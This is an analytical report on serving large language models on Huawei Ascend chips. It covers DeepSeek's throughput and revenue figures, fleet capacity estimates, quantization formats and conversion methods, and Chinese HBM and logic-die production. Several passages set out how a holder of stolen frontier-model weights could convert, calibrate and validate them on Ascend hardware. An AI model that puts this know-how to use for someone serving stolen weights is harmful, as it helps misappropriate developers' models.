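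DeepSeek's table also compares the 950DT with a competitor's chip that it doesn't name. The reporter 赵 (2026) concludes in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that it is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, since those are the Nvidia chips DeepInfer supports. At 80% load and off-peak prices, a 950DT earns 117.9 yuan an hour (about $17.60), or 37% of the competitor's 318.1 yuan. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), which summarizes brokers' research, puts the 950DT's throughput at 33% of the competitor's in prefill and 42% in decode. The revenue figure lies between the two, as it should if it reflects both stages.

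In prefill, the 950DT did better than its specifications suggest. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a column on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, puts the chip's rated arithmetic speed at only 17.9% of the competitor's. The attention kernels help explain the difference. On the Ascend 950, DeepSeek's FlashMLA reaches 425 trillion operations a second in prefill and 372 trillion in decode, which DeepSeek says are 98.5% and 86.1% of what the chip can do. These figures are consistent, since both imply a peak of about 432 trillion. On the B200, the same library reaches 1,350 trillion and 1,024 trillion. DeepSeek's engineers used nearly all of the weaker chip's capacity, and the gap was narrower than on paper, whereas Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's software to make it wider.

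The gap also depends on how busy the chips are. The 950DT was only 7% behind its Nvidia competitor with eight users, but 64% behind with 256. At low load, each user of the Huawei chip received 332 tokens a second. The chip probably spends much of its time at low load on fixed delays, such as launching kernels and passing messages, which are similar on both systems. As the batch grows, bandwidth and computing power matter more, and Nvidia has more of both. An operator with plenty of Huawei chips could offer very fast answers by keeping the load low, but one trying to get the most out of each chip would face the full gap.

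DeepSeek chose which figures to publish. *DeepSeek：昇腾每小时118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026), a favorable commentary, points out that they cover two hours, one type of machine and one model, and that the 80% load is an assumption. The figures don't show how often chips fail over weeks of service. But the code is public, so anyone with 950DTs can check the speeds, and DeepSeek measured the system while customers were using it.

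The main limitation in applying these figures to a copied frontier model is that they are for V4.1 Flash, the smaller model, and DeepSeek has not published comparable ones for V4-Pro on the 950. V4-Pro's developers stored most of its weights at 4 bits, so its 1.6 trillion parameters take up a little over 800 GB. Six or seven 950DTs, with 144 GB each, could hold them and leave some room for caches. The Chinese company MiniMax released a still larger model, M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters and 66 billion active, on December 4 and had already deployed it on the 950DT, according to 科创板日报's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026). MiniMax puts M4's throughput at 1,589 tokens a second per chip and says this matches rival models on Nvidia's GB300, according to Downing's *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (2026). Because the comparison is between different models,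 M4 being more efficient may account for much of the result. M4 also moves part of its KV cache onto solid-state drives because HBM is limited.

### What 16,000 chips could serve

In a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, Cunningham (2026) modeled what such a fleet could do.

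| Model served | Tokens a day in theory | Tokens a day in practice |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 6.9 trillion | 3.1–4.8 trillion |
| V4-Flash (mostly Flash for the practical figure) | 24 trillion | 11–17 trillion |

The totals count both the text the model reads and the text it writes. The theoretical figures come from the chips' specifications, and the practical ones allow for network delays, failures and uneven demand. For V4-Pro, the practical range is 2,200 to 3,500 tokens a second per chip. The whole fleet would draw about 23 MW if it consisted of CloudMatrix 384 supernodes.

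Cunningham estimated demand for DeepSeek's models at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding its free chat service, and concluded that 16,000 chips could plausibly meet it. Rising usage soon made that conclusion outdated. In July OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, sent DeepSeek about 1.1 trillion tokens a day. By early December it was sending 100 trillion a week, or about 14 trillion a day. DeepSeek said in October that a single cluster was handling 155 trillion a day, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026).

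Totals this large are plausible only because of caching. At the rates in DeepSeek's snapshot, one 950DT doing prefill at full load takes in 80 billion tokens a day but processes only 2.2 billion of them. Cunningham's theoretical figure for Flash is 1.5 billion tokens a day per chip for reading and writing together, in line with the number processed. His estimate therefore looks reasonable for new text, but a fleet whose users are mostly agents could handle many times more tokens. The number of chips a service needs can't be estimated reliably from its token count without knowing what share of the tokens came from the cache.

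### Four Ascends to one Nvidia chip

Liang's figures imply that four Ascends equal one Blackwell chip. To test this, Cunningham first compared the fleet estimate with a benchmark in which a rack of 72 GB300s processed 79 billion tokens a day, or about 12,700 a second per chip. Dividing that by the practical per-Ascend range for V4-Pro gives 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends per Nvidia chip. The benchmark used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia, so Cunningham settled on three to five. Cunningham also modeled the two systems and estimated that a GB300 has 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference throughput of a 950DT.

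DeepSeek's December figures now provide a measured comparison as well.

| Basis of comparison | Ascend chips per Nvidia chip | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth, 950DT and GB300 | about 2 | Cunningham |
| Decode throughput, V4.1 Flash | 2.4 | 中财网 |
| Revenue per hour, V4.1 Flash | 2.7 | 赵 |
| Modeled inference, 950DT and GB300 | 2.9–3.3 | Cunningham |
| Prefill throughput, V4.1 Flash | 3.0 | 中财网 |
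| Estimated inference, 16,000-chip fleet | 3–5 | Cunningham |
| Arithmetic speed in equivalent formats | about 5 | Cunningham |

Four to one is too pessimistic for a fleet of 950DTs serving a model written for them. At the measured ratio of 2.7, 16,000 of them would match about 5,900 B200s. But Liang spoke in July, before the 950DT's planned August launch, so the allocation may have included many weaker chips. The 950PR has a fifth of the GB300's memory bandwidth, so it takes about five to match one GB300 in decode. Four to one is a fair planning figure for a mixed fleet. It would be optimistic for a copied model whose holder hasn't yet written good kernels, and it doesn't apply to training, where Cunningham puts the ratio at eight or ten to one.

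Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as the GB300, and a third as much as the 910C, so using more chips doesn't necessarily take more electricity. The operator still has to find three or four times as many chips, along with the racks and network equipment for them.

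## Converting models to the number formats Chinese chips support

An operator can fit a model onto fewer chips by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. But a chip can calculate only in certain number formats, and a copied model may use one that Chinese chips don't support. Huawei's engineers ran into this problem with R1, which DeepSeek had trained in an 8-bit format that the Ascend 910C doesn't support.

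### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits give the power of two, and the mantissa bits give the digits. More exponent bits widen the range, and more mantissa bits make the values more precise. An integer format such as INT8 instead has 256 evenly spaced levels, and a separate scaling factor sets the spacing between them.

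The table shows how INT8 and FP4 represent two numbers from a group whose largest value is 1. For this group, the scaling factor is 1/127 in INT8 and 1/4 in FP4.

| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | 0.3 becomes | 0.003 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | 0.3008 | 0.00301 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 4 and 3 | 0.3125 | 0.0039 |
| INT8 | none | 0.2992 | 0 |
| FP4 (E2M1 version) | 2 and 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

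INT8 is more accurate than FP8 for the larger number but less accurate for the smaller one. FP4 is coarse for both because it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

Block formats make 4 bits usable by giving each small group of numbers its own scaling factor. If the largest weight in a block is 0.09, MXFP4 uses a factor of 1/64, and a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.023. If one weight in the block is 0.7, the factor has to rise to 1/8, and the 0.02 becomes zero. Such an outlier spoils the precision of every other number in its block, so smaller blocks contain the damage better. They also need more scaling factors, which take up memory. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, a Huawei study, give the specifications:

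| Format | Numbers per block | Scaling | Average bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 32 | a power of two | 8.25 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | a power of two | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | an 8-bit floating-point factor, plus one for the whole matrix | at least 4.5 |
| HiF4 | 64 | an 8-bit floating-point factor, plus 24 one-bit adjustments | 4.5 |

The MX formats are an industry standard. NVFP4 belongs to Nvidia and HiF4 to Huawei.

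### Chips per copy

The number of 128 GB chips it takes to hold a model the size of V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), counting only the weights, depends on the format:

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Chips needed | Time for 25 Ascend 910Cs to read all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,200 GB | 25 | 40 ms |
| 8 | 1,600 GB | 13 | 20 ms |
| 4 | 800 GB | 7 | 10 ms |

The time needed to read the weights from memory limits decode speed. Ignoring the KV caches, 25 chips could complete at most 25 steps a second with 16-bit weights and 100 with 4-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, an operator could instead run the model at about 25 steps a second on seven chips and use the other 18 for more copies.

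The scaling factors take up a little more memory, bringing the total to 850 GB with MXFP4, which still fits on seven chips. At 4.5 bits per weight, the total would be 900 GB, slightly more than seven chips can hold.

A working service needs more than this minimum. vLLM's setup guide for Ascend servers, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, specifies at least two servers, each with eight 128 GB chips, for a version with 4-bit weights. Much of the extra memory is used for KV caches and working space. For inputs of around a million tokens, the guide suggests 32 chips, half for prefill and half for decode, with each half handling at most four requests at a time.

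Using fewer bits can also make older chips usable again. At 8 bits, V4-Flash takes up about 280 GB, too much for a server with eight 32 GB Ascend 910Bs, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, a guide from the software vendor Alauda. With most weights at 4 bits, it takes up about 151 GB, and Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)* describes it running on one such server.

### Storing a format without calculating in it

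A chip can store numbers in a format that its arithmetic units can't multiply, if software expands each block into a supported format just before using it. This saves memory and bandwidth, so decode gets faster. It doesn't reduce the arithmetic, so prefill gains little, and the expansion takes some time.

Nvidia's customers also store data in formats their chips can't calculate in directly. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the H100's generation of chips, which have no 4-bit floating-point units. The method uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format, to store activations (the intermediate values a model calculates from its input) and to send data between chips. It does the main calculations in FP8.

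MindIE's *W4A8混合量化*, a guide to Huawei's serving software, describes a similar compromise for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The routed experts, which each process only some of the tokens, have 4-bit weights. Their activations use 8 bits, as do the weights and activations in the attention layers and the shared expert. W4A8 refers to this combination of 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. vLLM's *Release notes* list a W4A8 option with MXFP4 weights for the Ascend 950, which does have 4-bit units.

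SGLang expands files in GGUF, a popular format for compressed open models, to 16 bits as it loads them, according to its *Quantization on Ascend*. A 4-bit GGUF file therefore saves disk space but no chip memory, and a model of V4-Pro's size would still need 25 chips.

Converting weights from 4 bits to 8 can be exact. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, explains that FP8 has two more exponent bits than FP4, enough to absorb the differences between neighboring blocks' scaling factors if those factors aren't too far apart. DeepSeek checked that V4's weights meet this condition.

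### From FP8 to INT8 on the Ascend 910C

R1's conversion was harder because FP8 and INT8 space their values differently. Both of Huawei's serving teams used post-training quantization, which changes the numbers in a finished model without retraining it.

Zuo and colleagues converted the large matrix multiplications, which account for most of the computation. They left small but sensitive parts at 16 or 32 bits, such as certain normalization steps and the gates that choose experts.

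The engineers then ran sample text through the model to measure how large its activations became, a step called calibration. This is harder with a mixture-of-experts model, because a rarely chosen expert may process almost none of the text. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* describes enlarging the sample until every expert had processed at least four examples.

During calibration, the team found that the range of R1's activations was 10 to 100 times as wide as that of its weights. To narrow the activations' range, they used SmoothQuant, which divides the activations by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. With a factor of 10, an activation of 80 and a weight of 0.05 become 8 and 0.5, and their product is still 4. The INT8 scale for the activations can then be finer, so small values no longer round to zero.

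A second method, GPTQ, rounds the weights a few at a time. After each rounding, it adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to cancel part of the error. Zuo and colleagues also clipped extreme values separately in each block of weights and added small corrections to the model's calculations.

The conversion happens once, before the service starts. The weights keep one fixed scaling factor per output channel, and the chip calculates a new factor for each token's activations while the model runs. The procedure needs varied sample text but not the developer's training data, so someone with stolen weights could carry it out. In Huawei's tests, R1 lost less than one percentage point on every benchmark.

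### Accuracy at 8 and 4 bits

Zhao and colleagues tested more formats on two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Huawei's openPangu-7B. The table shows the average loss compared with BF16 on four benchmarks when they applied simple rounding to both weights and activations.

| Format | Qwen3-8B | openPangu-7B |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | none | 0.5% |
| MXFP8 | none | 1.4% |
| HiF8 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| INT4 | 72.3% | 67.4% |
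| MXFP4 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| NVFP4 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| HiF4 | 3.5% | 3.0% |

The choice of format hardly matters at 8 bits, where SmoothQuant removed most of the remaining accuracy loss, but it matters a great deal at 4 bits. With INT4, Qwen's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 78.4% to 2.6%. SmoothQuant and another correction method didn't fix INT4's losses, though they cut MXFP4's loss on Qwen to around 7%.

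Most of the difficulty in conversion comes from activations. *An Empirical Study of openPangu Quantization on Ascend NPUs* (2026) found a clear performance gap between models with only their weights at 4 bits and models with both weights and activations at 4 bits, and identified activation outliers as a major obstacle. Large models tolerate compressed weights well down to about 3 bits. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) measured an average performance loss for DeepSeek-V3 of 1.35% with weights at roughly 4 bits, 1.85% at 3 bits, and 14.66% at 2 bits.

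W4A8 gets most of the memory savings with little loss of accuracy. According to vLLM, the W4A8 version of V4-Pro scored 89.9% on graduate-level science questions when run on Ascend servers of the 910C's generation. DeepSeek reports 90.1% for the model at its highest reasoning setting. The test has 198 questions, so the difference amounts to less than one question.

Full 4-bit calculation is riskier, and how much accuracy falls varies by model. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated it on Ascend 910Bs by rounding the numbers to 4-bit values and then calculating at higher precision. NVFP4 lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's average score by only 0.6 points. But it lowered the score of LongCat, a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan, from 59.2% to 38.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while barely changing its scores on several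 easier tests. With HiF4, LongCat scored 58.0% on MMLU.

Luo and colleagues work for Huawei, which designed HiF4. Some of their results look like chance. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 5.2 points higher on mathematics in HiF4 than in BF16, although rounding a model's numbers is unlikely to make it better at mathematics. Differences of a point or two between formats therefore mean little, but LongCat's loss of 20 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

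Short tests can also miss errors that build up over long reasoning. *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested reasoning models on Ascend chips and found them stable with weights, activations and caches all at 8 bits. With 4-bit weights and activations, three models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters broke down on long problems, which the paper calls "logic collapse". Some never produced the marker that ends an answer. Much larger models may tolerate 4-bit formats better, but the risk matters for agents because they also produce long outputs.

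Long inputs make it tempting to compress the KV cache as well. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, an 8-bit cache did little harm to Qwen's accuracy. When they combined 4-bit calculation with a 4-bit cache, openPangu lost 11% to 14% of its accuracy with HiF4 and more than 60% with MXFP4.

### UE8M0 and Huawei's own formats

On August 21, 2025, DeepSeek released its V3.1 model and announced that the model used "UE8M0 FP8" scaling. It added in a comment that the format was for "the upcoming next-generation domestic chips", according to Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*. DeepSeek didn't name a chipmaker, Jiang reported in *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency*.

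The weights remained ordinary FP8 numbers. Their scaling factors used the UE8M0 format, which has no sign bit, 8 exponent bits and no mantissa, so every factor is a power of two. Multiplying by a power of two only changes a number's exponent. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) notes that applying such a scale needs no floating-point multiplier, which makes the chip simpler.

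MXFP8 and MXFP4 use the same kind of scaling factor. In DeepSeek's FP8 weights, each 128 by 128 block shares one factor. A chip with MXFP8 units can repeat that factor for each group of 32 numbers and use the weights unchanged. R1's weights would need to be rounded again because DeepSeek used more finely graded factors for them.

Four weeks after DeepSeek's comment, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen announced in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, that the Ascend 950 would support FP8, MXFP8 and MXFP4 (Xu, 2025). When post-training V4, DeepSeek rounded the expert weights to MXFP4 at each step so that the model learned to work with the rounded values. Because of this quantization-aware training, the released weights are already in a format the 950 can calculate in, and operators don't need to calibrate them.

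Huawei also has two formats of its own. One of them, HiF8, shifts bits between exponent and mantissa according to the size of the number. It is most precise near 1 and reaches down to 2⁻²², compared with 2⁻⁹ for the common FP8 format. That range suits training, where some values are tiny. A trained model's weights cluster between about 2⁻⁹ and 2⁻⁵, so HiF8 leaves many of its values unused during inference unless software rescales the weights first.

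HiF4 refines each block's main scaling factor with one-bit adjustments for groups of eight and four numbers. Each adjustment either doubles the scale or leaves it unchanged. On random test data, Luo and colleagues found that NVFP4's mean squared error was 1.32 times HiF4's, and MXFP4's was 1.89 times HiF4's. They also calculated that HiF4 needs about a third as much extra chip area as NVFP4. But Xu announced HiF4 for the Ascend 960, due in late 2027, so these results are little evidence of what Huawei's current chips can do.

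Information on other Chinese chips is limited. BestHub's blog post *What Is UE8M0 FP8 and Why It’s Boosting China’s Next‑Gen AI Chips* states that many of them combine 16-bit floating point with INT8 and have no FP8 units, but it doesn't give details for individual chips.

| Chip | 8-bit formats | 4-bit floating-point formats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | INT8 | none | Zuo and colleagues; Xu |
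| Ascend 950 | FP8, MXFP8, HiF8 | MXFP4 | Xu |
| Ascend 960 (planned) | FP8, MXFP8, HiF8 | MXFP4, HiF4 | Xu |
| Many other Chinese chips | INT8 | not stated | BestHub |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H800) | FP8 | none | Zhang and colleagues |
| Nvidia Blackwell | FP8, MXFP8 | MXFP4, NVFP4 | Luo and colleagues |

Supporting a new format doesn't automatically make a chip faster. The 950 is rated at 1,000 trillion FP8 operations a second, a third less than the older 910C's rating for INT8. The 950 is faster only in MXFP4, at 2,000 trillion, and a model can use that speed only if it stays accurate enough with 4-bit activations.

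### What a copied American model would need

A model stored in BF16 runs on Ascend chips without conversion if its holder has enough of them. Rounding it to MXFP8 on the 950 is routine, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the model would lose little accuracy. Converting it to 8 bits on the 910C would require the same calibration and outlier treatment as R1.

A model in Nvidia's FP8 format can run on the 950 almost unchanged. For the 910C, its holder could convert it to BF16, which takes twice the memory and halves the rated arithmetic speed, and serve that version while engineers prepared one in INT8.

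NVFP4 is the most awkward format to convert. Its scaling factors aren't limited to powers of two, so converting to MXFP4 means rounding the weights again, and MXFP4 had the larger losses in Huawei's tests. Converting to BF16 is exact, because a weight times its block's scaling factor never needs more than six significant binary digits and BF16 has room for eight. But a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would then need 25 chips instead of eight. MXFP8 is a reasonable compromise, with a small rounding loss and a need for 13 chips.

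The holder could also keep the weights in NVFP4 and expand each block during the calculation, but someone would have to write a kernel for this. vLLM's kernel for the 950, which combines MXFP4 weights with 16-bit activations, could serve as a starting point.

Converting from MXFP4 to NVFP4 is easier but can still go wrong. In Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 NVFP4* (2026), a user describes converting V4-Flash's experts for Nvidia chips without rounding error. At first, the user left the module that guesses upcoming tokens in the old format, and it didn't load correctly. Only about 15% of its guesses were right, so guessing slowed the model down until the user converted that module too.

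If calibration weren't enough, the holder could try a short round of quantization-aware training, as DeepSeek did, though this would take far more computing than calibration. A developer who imitates a model by distillation can avoid the problem by choosing, from the start, a format that suits Chinese chips.

The holder of stolen weights can measure how much the conversion degraded the model by running a slow BF16 copy on the same chips and comparing the two versions' answers. The comparison would have to include long agent tasks and every language the service will handle. An expert calibrated on only four examples may work well on common text but poorly on the specialized material routed to it.

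## How many chips China can make: memory from CXMT and logic from SMIC

V4-Pro's weights alone fill between seven and 25 chips, depending on the number format. The number of copies of such a model that China could run therefore depends on how many accelerators it can make or obtain, and in 2026 the scarcest part is HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but that only 240,000 of them will have Chinese-made HBM.

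### How HBM is made

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. A memory maker prints hundreds of identical dies on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 cm across. For HBM it also etches narrow holes through each die and fills them with copper, so signals can pass between layers. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) reports that CXMT's newest memory has 3,000 of these vertical connections per layer. The maker grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimeter, cuts it into dies and stacks 8 or 12 of them, joining the layers with tiny solder bumps. A packaging plant then mounts the stacks beside the logic die on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. HBM gets its speed from this short, very wide link. A stack of HBM3E, the fifth generation, has 1,024 data lines and delivers about 1.2 TB a second.

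Yield is the share of dies or stacks that work well enough to use. Losses multiply because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If 98% of layers bond correctly, about 85% of eight-layer stacks work and 78% of 12-layer stacks. At 95%, the figures fall to 66% and 54%. Packaging adds another risk, since a stack that fails after mounting can waste a good logic die and several good stacks.

HardverFokusz.hu puts CXMT's yield at 30% for making the dies and 70% for the later steps, which multiply to 21%, in line with the total of about 20% that it reports. Most of the loss therefore happens before stacking. If all the later losses came from bonding, about 95.6% of layers would bond correctly, and a 12-layer stack would cut the total yield to about 18%. This helps explain why Epoch AI expects the first Ascend 950DTs to have 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB. The chip has four stacks, each holding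 24 GB with eight layers or 36 GB with 12. A 144 GB chip with one failed stack would have 108 GB, so the 96 GB version is probably a deliberate design for shorter stacks.

### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT began making HBM3E earlier than it had planned, despite delays to the previous generation, HBM3. In October 2025 DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported that CXMT would start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. In mid-2026 an industry source quoted in Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* said the HBM3 schedule "keeps being pushed back". In late summer, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was already making HBM3E in small quantities.

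On October 28, Reuters published the first yield figures, from two sources who put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. One source said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E in tests. That could matter for the 950DT, which needs 1 TB a second from each of its four stacks to reach its rated bandwidth of 4 TB a second. Standard HBM3 delivers about 0.8 TB a second per stack, which would give the chip 3.3 TB a second.

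Estimates of CXMT's HBM3E yield from early December differ. *중 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley put the yield at about 40% and said volume production had begun in November. Two days earlier, Nomura had put the yield after final testing at about 25%. Both could be right if Morgan Stanley's figure covers only the dies, since the 70% yield of later steps would reduce 40% to 28%, close to Nomura's estimate. If 40% is the yield of finished stacks, CXMT is getting 60% more memory from each wafer than it would at 25%.

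Low early yields are normal. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly had yields of only 10% to 20% when they began making HBM3E in 2024, and people in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. CXMT's packaging capacity may not grow as quickly. DigiTimes expected a new HBM packaging plant in Shanghai to open by the end of 2025, but 장 now gives the date as the end of 2026.

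CXMT has plenty of ordinary DRAM capacity but lacks the equipment and experience to turn more of it into working HBM stacks. Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis's estimates, puts HBM at less than 9% of CXMT's wafers in 2026. US controls slow the shift to HBM but leave gaps. Epoch AI notes that they cover etching machines from America's Lam Research but not from Japan's Tokyo Electron, and don't cover machines for cutting wafers into dies. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) add that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. They think it can do without the restricted bonding machines by running older ones more slowly.

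### Memory for the 2026 Ascends

Epoch AI matched each kind of Ascend with the memory that fits it and estimated how many chips each source could support:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | probably a cheaper memory than HBM, from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
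| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 controls and their enforcement. They estimate the total foreign stockpile at 13 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes each stack holds 16 GB and that Huawei got 80% of them, or about 166 million GB. By the end of 2025, Huawei had built about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. If a fifth of the memory was lost in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, those chips used about 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after similar losses. Memory smuggled in 2025 raises that number to 430,000. Once that memory runs out, Huawei has to rely on new smuggling and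 Chinese production.

The smuggling estimate is much less certain. Epoch AI looked at CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung memory allegedly involved in the trade. It treated their unusually high revenue as smuggling income and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per GB. Patel and colleagues thought this channel had closed by September 2025, though others may have opened. The assumed price may also be too low, since TrendForce reports that HBM on China's grey market typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. At a higher price, the same revenue would mean less memory and fewer chips.

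The figure for Chinese HBM looks optimistic too. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished Ascend, so wafers that CXMT started in November won't become chips until about April 2027. The 240,000 chips would have to use memory from XMC and whatever CXMT made before volume production. An article reposted on the forum SemiWiki gives a production goal of only about 100,000 for the 950DT, which is weak evidence but fits the dates better.

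The 950PR is Huawei's main way around the HBM shortage, because it uses a different kind of memory. At 128 GB each, 750,000 of them need 96 million GB, more than four times the 23 million GB in the 950DTs that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese HBM. If the 950PR needed HBM, Huawei could have built only a small fraction of them.

The 950PR's slower memory suits its smaller compute dies. It has about half the H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed and about half its memory bandwidth, so the ratio between them is almost the same. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 matches the 950PR in both 4-bit speed and bandwidth. But the 950PR is less useful when the cache already holds most of the input, as in DeepSeek's agent traffic, because little prefill remains. An operator could then use it for decode, at about 40% of the 950DT's speed.

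### Arithmetic and bandwidth give different totals

Epoch AI converts these chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each one's peak arithmetic speed by that of an Nvidia H100. Either version of the 950 counts as about half an H100, and the older 910C counts as about three-quarters. The 1.5 million Ascends come to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million, so Huawei's output is a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

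Decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and by that measure Huawei does better:

| Chips counted | Share of Nvidia's output by arithmetic speed | Share by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 950DTs with Chinese HBM, 2026 | about 0.5% | 1.4% |
| The same plus 950PRs, 2026 | about 2% | about 3% |
| All Ascends, 2026 | just under 4% | 5% to 6% |
| Ascends with Chinese HBM, 2028 | about 1% | 3.2% |

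Epoch AI gives the bandwidth shares for chips with Chinese HBM. The other two follow from its chip counts and the chips' rated bandwidth.

Epoch AI's main forecast is that Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028, counting only chips with Chinese HBM. This excludes the 950PR, whose memory is probably also Chinese. Including it raises what Huawei could make with domestic memory in 2026 from about 0.5% to 2% of Nvidia's output, measured by arithmetic speed. The narrower count may be better for later years, because Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include another chip with such slow memory.

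Nvidia's lead over Huawei in HBM should shrink faster than its lead in total arithmetic speed or total bandwidth. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and 2.7 times as much arithmetic speed per gigabyte, so its lead in total arithmetic speed is nearly 200 to one. Epoch AI expects the HBM gap to shrink to 11 to one by 2028 as CXMT expands, but Nvidia will then have nine times as much arithmetic speed per gigabyte, so its lead in total arithmetic speed will still be about 100 to one. Over the same period, Nvidia's bandwidth per gigabyte goes from slightly below Huawei's to 2.9 times as high, so the gap in total bandwidth falls from 71 to one to 32 to one.

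These shares of Nvidia's output matter most for competition in training, where developers need larger and larger clusters to keep up. The number of chips needed to run a copied model doesn't depend on how many Nvidia makes. DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 accelerators, which Cunningham thought could plausibly meet demand for its models in mid-2026, is about 1% of Huawei's production for the year. Production equal to a small share of Nvidia's can therefore be a lot of capacity for one model, but it would be much less adequate if every Chinese company wanted to serve agents to hundreds of millions of people.

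### SMIC and the logic dies

SMIC makes the Ascend 950's compute dies with its N+3 process, which Epoch AI describes as 7 nm-class, though some press reports call it 5 nm. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto the wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength short enough to print fine patterns in a single exposure. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and builds up each fine layer in several passes. This takes longer and costs more, and each pass can introduce errors. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at 5 nm or larger until at least the end of the decade.

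Huawei improved its chances by making the dies smaller. If defects are spread evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without one is

e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. To show the effect, Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70% for one of Huawei's phone chips, which measures 137 square millimeters. The same defect density gives:

| Die | Area in square millimeters | Share without a defect |
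|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 12% |

A wafer has room for about 140 dies of the 950's size, of which about 50 would be defect-free, or about 80 of the 910C's size, of which about 14 would be. Although the 950's dies are smaller, their total defect-free area per wafer would still be about twice the 910C's. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* likewise identifies smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for China to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

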